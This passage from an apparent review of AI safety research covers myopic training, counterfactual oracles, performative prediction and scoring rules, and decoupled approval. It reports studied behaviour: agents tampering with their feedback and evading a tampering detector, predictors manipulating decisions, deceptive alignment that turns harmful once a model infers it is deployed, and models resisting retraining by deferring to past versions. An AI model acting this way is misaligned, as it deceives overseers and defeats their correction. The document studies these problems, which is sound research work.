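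Drift can take a predictor far from what would have happened without its prediction. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. The donor then rewrites the cheque for £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of £0, so the only accurate prediction is £0 and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is the donor's maximum of £2,000,000, again regardless of what the donor originally intended to give.

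Armstrong acknowledged that real donors are not like this and that predictions only weakly affect most real outcomes. The exception is a prediction that suggests a new course of action. If a trusted AI forecasts zero profit for a healthy company, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close it, which makes the forecast true. Armstrong doubted that a simple predictor would suddenly discover such a forecast, but feared that a predictor could learn this kind of manipulation gradually, starting from small effects on ordinary forecasts.

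### Does a predictor know that it is predicting?

To steer deliberately, a predictor must represent the fact that its output affects the world. The forum user John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that it probably wouldn't, because machine-learning systems treat data about themselves like any other data. A predictor might know that a machine called Predict-O-Matic exists without connecting it to its own calculations. It also can't use its answer as an input before it has finished computing that answer.

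Hubinger disagreed, expecting training to merge the part of the predictor that makes predictions with its model of the world. Training tends to favor simpler models, and a predictor that has to model itself would otherwise store the same information in both places.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced much of the disagreement to the training method. If developers train a predictor on a fixed set of past events and then freeze it, its predictions cannot affect the data used to score them. But if they have it predict future events and then adjust it based on what happens, training will favor models that find self-fulfilling answers. Developers might do this while believing they were still doing ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

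Vanessa Kosoy's comment described a predictor that does not model its own influence on outcomes but still ends up always predicting the same one. Each round has two possible outcomes, A and B. If the prediction is A, A happens 99% of the time. If the prediction is B, B always happens. The predictor treats the probability of B as fixed, estimates it from past rounds and predicts B with that frequency. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the estimate rises slightly, and in the long run it predicts B every time. Keeping a model from representing itself may therefore prevent it from steering outcomes, but does not stop its predictions from drifting in this way.

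### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) had already proposed a way to break the loop in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. They then designed a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing by giving that answer.

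After the oracle answers a question, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure". Nobody sees the erased answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is the accuracy score. The oracle does not know in advance whether an erasure will happen, so it answers as if one will, because its answer can't earn anything otherwise. In that case nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't influence F. The best the oracle can do is report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

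In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai explained the scheme in ordinary machine-learning terms. The erased episodes are the training data, and people use the answers from the other episodes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When a prediction was published, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is published. The oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. A predictor trained on published answers would move toward 10.5, because the company earns 10.5 when that is the published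 prediction.

One drawback of the design is that people learn what would have happened without the oracle, which may not be what will happen now. Sometimes that is what they want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where the best answers are warnings that don't come true because people act on them.

Another drawback is that the oracle learns only from erased answers. If developers erase 1% of answers, they get one training example per hundred questions and have to do without the erased answer. They can't ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The same problem would arise if several organizations ran oracles without coordinating their erasures. Questions must also have answers that an automated system can measure. To ask whether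 a medical treatment works, developers must be prepared to test the treatment after an erasure.

The design also depends on myopia. An oracle that optimized its performance on later questions could use the answers people read to make those questions easier, even though it gets no reward for the answers themselves. Armstrong noted that the guarantee assumes an oracle that minimizes its error on each question independently.

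### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether standard training methods produce this kind of independence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by learning what its users like, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away is "hidden" if the algorithm learns as though it weren't there. The experiments looked for changes in training that would make the algorithm respond to such an incentive.

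Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move, which it cannot see. The reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. This is the same kind of choice as Xu and Hubinger's button. An agent with a discount factor below 0.5 should defect, so one with a discount factor of zero passes the test if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates.

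The basic learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It adjusted that number using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a discount factor of zero, and it almost always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best-performing 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked learners only by their reward on the last of the T steps, and tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When the population was large and T was small, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each one still learned with a discount factor of zero.

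One reason is that selection covers a longer period than any single update. A learner that cooperates at one step has a higher reward at the next, so selection at that point favors it. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, which a longer period cannot explain. The researchers' other explanation was that a learner's current move is correlated with its previous one. A learner that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so it tends to collect the higher reward. In their example, five agents are all cooperating and earning 0 when one switches to defection. It earns 1/2, and selection copies it over another agent. At the next step, the original defector's previous defection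 lowers its reward to −1/2, so selection overwrites it, which prevents defection from taking over the population.

To isolate this effect, they tested Q-learning without any selection among learners. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again zero, and the learner took a random action 10% of the time. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that usually repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and this can make the two actions look about equally good.

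In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and its value estimates for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. In the others it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But this failure required a special starting point, in which the agent had one artificial memory of mutual defection and its previous move was set to cooperation. Without something like this, it always learned to defect. The failure resembles evidential decision theory, because the learner credits an action for good results that occur alongside it but aren't caused by it.

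The same pattern appeared in a supervised test with two quantities to predict. The best prediction for both was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way made the best predictions, while those trained with population-based training often predicted one quantity less accurately in a way that made the other easier to predict later.

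The tests show that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behavior. They provide little evidence about myopic cognition, since a policy consisting of one number can't plan or have goals. The far-sighted behavior came from the training process around the learner, so developers who want myopic training would have to consider every process that selects among models, including their own choice of which version to keep. Hubinger later cited these experiments as a reason to think that rewards alone would not reliably produce myopia, and that developers would have to inspect how a model works.

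### The recommender, and a remedy

A second set of experiments simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the service displayed the network's top choice. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles. The more users liked what they saw, the more likely they were to return. The network was trained only to predict clicks, either on its own or as one of 20 networks with population-based training applied every ten steps.

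Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. A single type of user typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. When networks are compared at the same accuracy, however, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more above it. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, it can show that a training method increases such changes, but not how large they are on a real service.

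The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favors cooperation. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, although with ten learners and T = 1, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended with the learner mostly cooperating.

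Context swapping did not work for the recommender. Once the simulated audiences had diverged, a network moved to a new audience faced a different prediction problem. The swaps slowed learning under ordinary training and did not noticeably reduce the changes caused by population-based training. A real service usually has only one audience, which would be a further obstacle.

### Scoring rules when forecasts matter

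Another response is to change how developers score predictions. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. The quadratic rule in the bank example and the logarithmic rule used to train language models are both strictly proper. But the definition assumes that a forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper.

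Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the forecast influences the outcome and exactly one forecast is self-fulfilling, but a different forecast scores better. This holds even when a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

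They also found that for questions with two possible outcomes, if the forecast's influence is bounded, developers can design a scoring rule that brings the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Developers can also change what the system optimizes. Several methods that repeatedly adjust forecasts to observed outcomes, without crediting the forecaster for changing those outcomes, end at or near fixed points. This makes the forecasts honest, but there can be more than one honest forecast, such as 10% and 90% in the bank example.

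For questions with two outcomes, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

A decision-maker can also ask for conditional predictions, which are separate forecasts for each action they might take. If the forecast influences the world only through the choice of action, fixing the action removes that influence. But the predictor can still manipulate the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which someone wants a good outcome and has two options, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with 25%. If the predictor is honest, the person chooses the first option, and the predictor's expected score under the logarithmic rule is about −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the person chooses the second, whose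 outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to about −0.56. The false forecast isn't penalized because only the forecast for the chosen action is scored.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and score each one by how much it beats the average of the others. The scores sum to zero, so a predictor gains nothing by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. The decision-maker believes the most favorable forecast for each option and picks the best option. If both predictors claim that the first option has a 20% chance, both score zero. If one switches to the honest 50%, the decision-maker chooses the first option, and the honest predictor gains about 0.22 while the other loses the same amount. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the option they would most prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that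 option. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, a model trained alone became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker did worse. Zero-sum training avoided these problems and could also remove manipulation a model had already learned. To make the test hard, the training rewarded models for influencing the choice. Hudson suggested that the same behavior could arise without such a reward if a model searches over its possible predictions, if developers use population-based training, or if a model trained only on past events later infers that it can affect new ones.

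The proofs assume that the predictors all know the true probabilities and that each treats the others' forecasts as fixed. The second assumption fails if two predictors are copies of one model and each expects the other to give the same answer as itself. Both then expect a score of zero whatever they report, so the zero-sum rule gives them no reason to be honest.

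## 2020: The dispute over short-sighted training

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared eleven concrete plans for training advanced AI and gave myopia some role in nine of them. Later that year Richard Ngo, a researcher at DeepMind, argued that short-sighted training would have major drawbacks and that nobody had identified a clear safety benefit.

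### Nine proposals out of eleven

The simplest proposal that uses myopia is imitative amplification. A person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate their joint answers. They repeat this with each improved model. With unlimited training, the result would be HCH, the endless tree of consultations. A person working with an earlier version of the model periodically inspects the current one for deception.

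As in 2019, Hubinger suggested that the inspector look for myopia instead of deception itself. A model would count as myopic if it chose its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and not by the output's consequences. Developers could also build the inspection into training to steer the model away from deception before it appears. But training could then produce a model that passes the inspection without being myopic.

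| Proposal | Role of myopia |
|---|---|
| Imitative amplification with periodic inspection | The property that the inspector checks |
| Imitative amplification with inspection built into training | The property that training enforces |
| Approval-based amplification, where the model seeks the overseer's approval | The same, and the reward also covers only one step |
| STEM AI, trained only on science, engineering and mathematics | One of two ways to keep the model within its subject; the other is to prevent any internal search |
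| Narrow reward modeling, where a second model learns a person's ratings and supplies the reward | A check on the agent |
| Recursive reward modeling, where earlier models help the person give ratings | A check that may have to cover whole episodes |
| Debate between two copies of a model | A possible substitute for banning deception |
| Amplification with an added reinforcement-learning goal | The same check, made harder because the added goal pushes the model away from myopia |
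| Amplification alongside a separate reinforcement-learning agent | A check on the question-answering model, which must predict a far-sighted agent while staying myopic |

The two remaining proposals do not rely on myopia. One is to train agents in an environment that rewards cooperation and then inspect them. The other is to verify that a predictor performs no search and then extract knowledge from it.

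When the reward depends on a whole episode, an inspector has to verify that the model is myopic over the episode. Hubinger expected this to be harder than verifying myopia over a single step, because per-episode myopia may be a less natural way for a model to work. In debate, the second debater must argue for a position that it does not believe, so a ban on all deception would prevent debate from working. Per-episode myopia might permit the deception that debate requires and still exclude deceptive alignment.

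In all nine, the inspector is looking for myopic cognition. Approval-based amplification also uses myopic reinforcement learning, which was Ngo's target.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

Ngo considered agents trained to maximize only their next reward. To make such an agent useful over a long period, the overseer has to score its actions by their predicted consequences.

Ngo regarded this as a severe handicap. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from a simple reward for winning. Training it myopically would have required an overseer who already understood the merits of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. An ordinary agent can send an email and be rewarded only when the reply shows how good the email was. The learning algorithm then passes credit back to the decision to send it. Ngo accepted that plans lasting decades require prediction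 under any method, since nobody can wait that long to give a reward.

Ngo's main claim was that the overseer's foresight restores the long-term incentives that the short horizon was supposed to remove. In reinforcement learning, the optimal Q-function gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ngo argued that an approval signal good enough to train a capable agent must serve much the same purpose.

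For example, suppose a robot gathers berries for two days and both days count equally. On the first day it can pick berries or build a ladder.

| Action on day 1 | Berries on day 1 | Berries on day 2 | Approval on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Build a ladder | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors building the ladder, because a total of 10 berries is better than 6. A robot with a discount factor of zero whose reward is each day's berries will pick berries instead, because 3 that day is better than 0. But if its reward is the overseer's approval, and approval equals the expected total, it will build the ladder even with a discount factor of zero.

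Ngo also showed how to go from approval back to reward. For any approval function M, define the reward as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With γ = 1, building the ladder earns 10 − 10 = 0 and picking earns 6 − 3 = 3, which are the first day's berries again. Every myopic training setup therefore has a far-sighted counterpart with the same best policy.

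The ladder is harmless, but the same argument applies to seizing a neighbor's orchard or disabling the robot's off switch. If either leads to 10 berries, an overseer who considers only berries will give it an approval of 10. In a more complicated world, the robot may also need to forecast harvests to predict the overseer's scores, so training would reward long-term planning. The two training methods can therefore favor the same behavior, but the motives they produce may differ, since a robot that wants tomorrow's berries and one that wants today's approval would both build the ladder.

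The equivalence fails if an agent can interfere with its own training. Ngo agreed that a far-sighted agent would then steer toward opportunities to raise its reward, while a myopic agent would learn to take such opportunities without seeking them out. But Ngo thought that with basic precautions, an agent was very unlikely to discover tampering by chance. An agent that did tamper would already have to want to, so developers would need to prevent that intention from forming.

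Manipulating people is easier to discover, and Ngo thought a myopic agent capable enough to be useful was just as dangerous in this respect. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the novel as a whole contains propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer must predict the rest. The overseer reads the propaganda in that prediction, is slightly persuaded by it, and scores the first paragraph a little higher. This reinforces the planning that led to the propaganda.

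An overseer whose forecasts were too vague to reproduce the propaganda would escape its influence. But Ngo argued that such an overseer also couldn't train an agent to build a rocket, because that requires approving particular nuts and bolts months before they are needed. Ngo expected engineering to depend on exact details more than persuasion does, so as forecasts became vaguer, they would become useless for building rockets before they became safe from propaganda. Ngo had no experiment to support this judgment.

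### What the replies conceded

Rohin Shah agreed that having to predict consequences is a handicap and that myopic training does not necessarily lead to myopic cognition. But he defended myopic training, arguing that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, while small errors in approval probably won't. One program trained on a boat-racing game had learned to go in circles collecting points. A person asked to approve each action would not have approved of this.

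In the berry example, suppose the robot can spend the first day painting stones red, which will make a camera that counts berries record 100 on the second day. Ordinary training gives the robot a reward of 100 if it ever tries this. An overseer scoring the action on the first day expects no berries from painted stones and gives the action 0. The two methods give the same reward only if the overseer's forecast includes the camera's mistake. Google DeepMind's MONA experiments tested this advantage of overseer scoring in 2025.

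Ngo answered that an overseer who can recognize a bad action could penalize it under ordinary training too. Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at assigning rewards, and suggested that the overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before scoring each one, which would reduce the handicap. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and pointed out that it removes the protection, because if the early actions manipulate the overseer into admiring the final result, the overseer will approve of all of them.

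Alex Turner doubted that the conversion formula showed much about danger. Any policy, even acting at random, is optimal for some reward function, yet most policies do not seek power. For approval to produce a dangerous policy, many separate judgments would have to favor the same dangerous plan. Ngo replied that the judgments are not really separate, because the overseer bases each one on the same expected outcome.

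Hubinger objected that the novel example does not apply to imitation. In imitative amplification, the overseer writes an answer, and the training score measures how much the model's answer differs from it. The overseer never evaluates what the model's answer would cause, so training does not reward the model for being persuasive. Ngo accepted this in theory but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods.

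Hubinger cared mainly about myopic cognition and thought far-sighted training might also produce it. Ngo asked what about myopic training would favor a model that tries to match HCH over one that adopts HCH's goals.

Demski sided partly with Ngo, arguing that if a model myopically imitates a far-sighted learner, calling its training myopic is little help in judging safety. Hubinger agreed that the two training setups are equivalent in that case, but said the models can still differ internally. If the learner has an odd habit, a model that imitates it copies the habit, while a model that pursues the reward directly does not. Demski also suggested that a useful definition should support Shah's claim, so that small errors in the training score would not cause large errors in outcomes. Independent mistakes in HCH's answers might meet this condition, but a single wrong conclusion about human values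 that spread through the tree would not. Demski did not know how to turn this condition into a definition.

Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that they differed mainly on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people usually do, relying on habits and learned rules. Ngo thought no such rules would exist for the new strategies that make an advanced system valuable. Both assumed an overseer more intelligent than the agent, and Shah did not expect myopic training to help much without one.

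### Feedback on an action not taken

An agent that maximizes only its next approval score still has an incentive to alter that score if it can do so in one step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, including Ngo, 2020) proposed a way to remove that incentive.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training then adjusts the policy using only the feedback on the action the agent asked about.

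Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. Under ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. Under decoupled approval, the action the agent asks about has no influence on whether it tampers. If it tampers 30% of the time, feedback on both actions therefore rises by an average of 3, giving working an average score of 4 and tampering 3. Working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

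Uesato and colleagues proved that their policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, makes the same updates on average as it would with uncorrupted feedback. The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every action equally. The result can fail if tampering instead adds 10 only to the feedback on tampering. If the uncorrupted feedback is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, an agent that tampers 30% of the time gets average feedback of 3 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper more. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, working still gets higher average feedback. The researchers thought their assumption was too strong for many practical settings, but suggested that decoupling might still work if tampering were rare enough.

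In an earlier remedy, which Shah described in the Alignment Newsletter, the agent evaluates its plans by its current reward function and ignores how tampering would change that function. Decoupled approval requires only a small change to standard learning algorithms.

The experiments used a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving the blocks. The overseer was a neural network that had learned the long-term value of each action from the true rewards and was not trained to penalize tampering.

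| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for one. The approval signal approximated an optimal Q-function, as in Ngo's argument. Myopic training still made a large difference because the agents could alter their feedback. The result does not contradict Ngo's view that tampering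 would be hard to discover in practice, since the simulation left the blocks within reach.

The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty from a trained tampering detector. That agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes, often without triggering the detector.

### How much the overseer should see

A human overseer, unlike the simulated one, can be persuaded. Decoupling protects the overseer from the effects of the action the agent takes, but the overseer still has to learn about the action the agent proposes. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that perfect decoupling is impossible because any information about an action changes the overseer's state of mind.

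Xu and Hubinger adapted Ngo's example of a novel to show the trade-off. An overseer who reads the propaganda novel may be persuaded by it and approve it. An overseer who sees only a summary is harder to persuade but worse at predicting how the book will affect readers. If the overseer rejects whatever is unclear, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain, which makes it less useful. Training the agent against a fixed model of the overseer would remove its reason to influence the real person, but developers would still have to train that model well.

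Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer must judge actions the agent never takes by imagining their results. Uesato and colleagues expected people to find larger actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, more natural to judge than individual movements. But one large action can set off a long series of small steps that ends in tampering, and a short horizon does not protect against this because the whole plan fits inside a single action.

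## Early 2021: How a short-sighted agent can still act for the future

Making the reward tamper-proof and the overseer impossible to manipulate would not settle how the agent itself reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia*, from March 2021, describes several ways an agent with a discount factor of zero could behave like a far-sighted one. Most of its examples use a button that gives +1 to the agent that presses it and takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. Xu and Hubinger treated the agent in each episode as a separate decision-maker with no interest in the others' rewards, and asked what could still lead it not to press the button.

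### A deal with an earlier self

Suppose an agent could make a deal with the agent in the previous episode, under which each refrains if and only if the other does. The present agent loses 1 by refraining but avoids a loss of 10 because its predecessor refrained. It ends up 9 better off within its own episode, so it would accept the deal even if it didn't care about later episodes.

The two agents can't negotiate, because the earlier episode is over. But they reason in nearly the same way, and each knows this. The present agent can conclude that if it presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and the present agent ends up with −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained too, and the present agent ends up with 0. This is called superrationality, which means cooperating without causal contact because agents who reason alike will choose alike.

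The agent may refrain from pressing even if it only weakly resembles its predecessor. Let p be the probability that the predecessor pressed if the present agent presses, and q the probability that it pressed if the present agent refrains. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10q, so the agent refrains whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.1. For example, if p is 70% and q is 50%, pressing is worth −6 and refraining −5. The agent must also think it sufficiently likely that it has a predecessor. Even if all the agents choose identically, one that is more than 90% sure of being the first will press.

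Whether the agent accepts this reasoning depends on its decision theory. A causal agent presses, because its predecessor's choice is already settled and pressing adds 1 either way. An evidential agent refrains if its own choice is evidence about what its predecessor did, but presses if it can look up what happened in the last episode, since its choice then provides no further evidence. An updateless agent refrains even then, because it chooses one policy for every episode, and refraining everywhere gives each agent 0 instead of −9. Xu and Hubinger suggested calling a decision theory that takes such considerations into account "non-myopic", however little the agent cares about the future. In the 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learners ended up cooperating with their past selves through a similar correlation, without any reasoning.

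In the comparison with deceptive alignment, refraining stands for behaving well in training and pressing stands for openly pursuing a wrong goal. For the deal to work on a myopic model, its predecessors' good behavior must benefit it now. Xu and Hubinger acknowledged that it isn't obvious what the benefit would be. One candidate is existence, since open misbehavior might have caused training to change the model so much that the present version never came about. Another is deployment, which is unlikely at any given moment but might be worth a vast amount to the model.

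Existence can be an incentive only for an updateless model, because a model that already knows it exists learns nothing new about its existence from its own choice. Deployment could also be an incentive for an evidential reasoner, provided the reasoner doesn't know whether it is in deployment.

### Not knowing which agent you are

An agent may be uncertain about when or where it is, or which copy it is, which philosophers call anthropic uncertainty. To show why this matters, Xu and Hubinger changed the button so that pressing it still gives +1 but takes 10 from every agent after step 1000. An agent that knows it is at step 3 presses the button. An agent that gives probability p to being past step 1000 values pressing at 1 − 10p, so it refrains once p exceeds 10%. If it considers itself equally likely to be at any step of the run, it refrains when the run is longer than about 1,111 steps.

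This agent does not need an unusual decision theory, because even a causal reasoner will count the penalty of 10 that its own press brings if it is past step 1000. An agent that also reasons superrationally would be far more cautious. Pressing at that stage would imply that at least 1,000 earlier agents pressed too, so if the penalties add up, the agent would refrain even if the probability of being past step 1000 were only about 0.01%.

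Xu and Hubinger also gave an example with two players. Alice and Bob are myopic and play a game like the prisoner's dilemma, with Alice's payoff listed first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

They expect both players to defect. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps the players' actions, so that Alice gets the payoff for what Bob tried to do and Bob gets the payoff for what Alice tried to do. Each player's expected payoff becomes the average of the two payoffs in the cell:

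| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0.5 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. She should therefore cooperate whatever Bob does, and the same is true for him, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

The original payoffs do not quite form a prisoner's dilemma, because Alice gets −1 against a defector whether she cooperates or defects. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but so are the two outcomes in which only one player defects. Raising the payoff for mutual defection to 0 makes the game a standard prisoner's dilemma without changing the conclusion. In both versions, cooperation is the better choice when the chance of a swap is above one in three.

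Neither player cares about the other, and ordinary causal reasoning is enough. Each only needs to be unsure whose payoff they will get. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people would choose fair rules for a society because they don't know what position they will have in it.

A model that can't tell training from deployment might behave well for a similar reason. Suppose that behaving well loses it 1 point now, that a deployed model gets 1,000 points if its earlier versions behaved well in training, and that the model thinks there is a 1% chance it is in deployment. The expected gain is 10 points, which exceeds the 1-point loss.

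This case differs from the altered button because the benefit depends on what earlier versions did. A causal reasoner would treat their actions as fixed, so the model has to reason superrationally as well. The same uncertainty would keep the model behaving well after its release. The model becomes dangerous if something resolves the uncertainty, such as a date later than any in its training data.

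### Owing your existence to a prediction

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, but before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays, while an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory and knows the coin landed tails keeps its money.

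The version in *Open Problems with Myopia* has two buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 and ends the environment, so no later agent will exist. DEFERENCE gives the agent −1 and the agent in the previous episode +10.

An agent could press STOP and take the +1, but its predecessor faced the same choice. Pressing DEFERENCE would have left the predecessor with 10 − 1 = 9 if its successor also pressed DEFERENCE, and with −1 if its successor pressed STOP. Since STOP would have given it 1, it would have pressed DEFERENCE if it expected its successor to do the same, and STOP otherwise. If the predecessor could predict its successor, then the present agent exists only because the predecessor expected it to press DEFERENCE. An updateless agent would press DEFERENCE for that reason, giving up the certain +1 from STOP. It would get −1 for doing so, and would get the +10 only if its own successor pressed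 DEFERENCE too.

The predecessor might make its prediction by simulating its successor. In that case, an agent deciding which button to press might itself be the simulation, and pressing STOP could prevent the real agent from existing. Such cases might be rare because simulating another agent is demanding, but Xu and Hubinger thought an agent could probably predict its successor's choice without a simulation, so the problem might arise more widely.

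A deployed model might similarly consider whether it would exist if it were the kind of model that ignored the values of its past versions. If it concluded that deferring to those values made its existence more likely, it might do so, especially if it had to give up little to defer partially. This would make training less effective at correcting wrong goals. For example, training might change the grid robot's goal from corner B to corner A. If the new robot believed that the old one had influenced what replaced it, it might still occasionally go to B on the old robot's behalf. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* repeated a related speculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a myopic AI believes that a future AI is simulating it in order to reward it for helping with a takeover.

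### A myopic goal for any behavior

All of these arguments depend on the agent wanting reward. A perfectly myopic agent whose only goal is "do not press the button" will refrain every time, under any decision theory and without any beliefs about its predecessors. An agent that just likes pressing buttons will press every time, so its pressing is not evidence of how far ahead it looks.

Xu and Hubinger pointed out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and 0 to everything else. The deceptive grid robot goes to A in two training episodes and to B in three deployment episodes. A robot that considers only the current episode, and wants to be at A in the first two and at B in the next three, does the same. Myopia alone therefore does not show that a model is safe.

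A more natural example is a model whose goal is to do well at stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network in training. Such a model would perform well throughout training without planning beyond the current step, and Xu and Hubinger considered it unsafe. They didn't expect such goals to matter much in practice, because "do well at SGD" seems more complicated than most things developers would train a model to do. They also doubted that any series of small improvements, which is how training works, would lead to this goal. Redwood Research was less dismissive in 2026, arguing that seeking reward is a simple goal that works across all of training.

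Readers also questioned the goal in the post's main example, which was originally an agent that myopically maximizes human approval. This agent was described in the post as safe in theory because a human would approve only safe actions. One reader objected that it was obviously unsafe, and another doubted that human approval would give any particular protection against a system much better at optimizing than people are. Xu and Hubinger replaced the example with a myopic imitator, noting that the two kinds of agent might behave very similarly even though imitation may be safer.

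### A decision theory that is dumb on purpose

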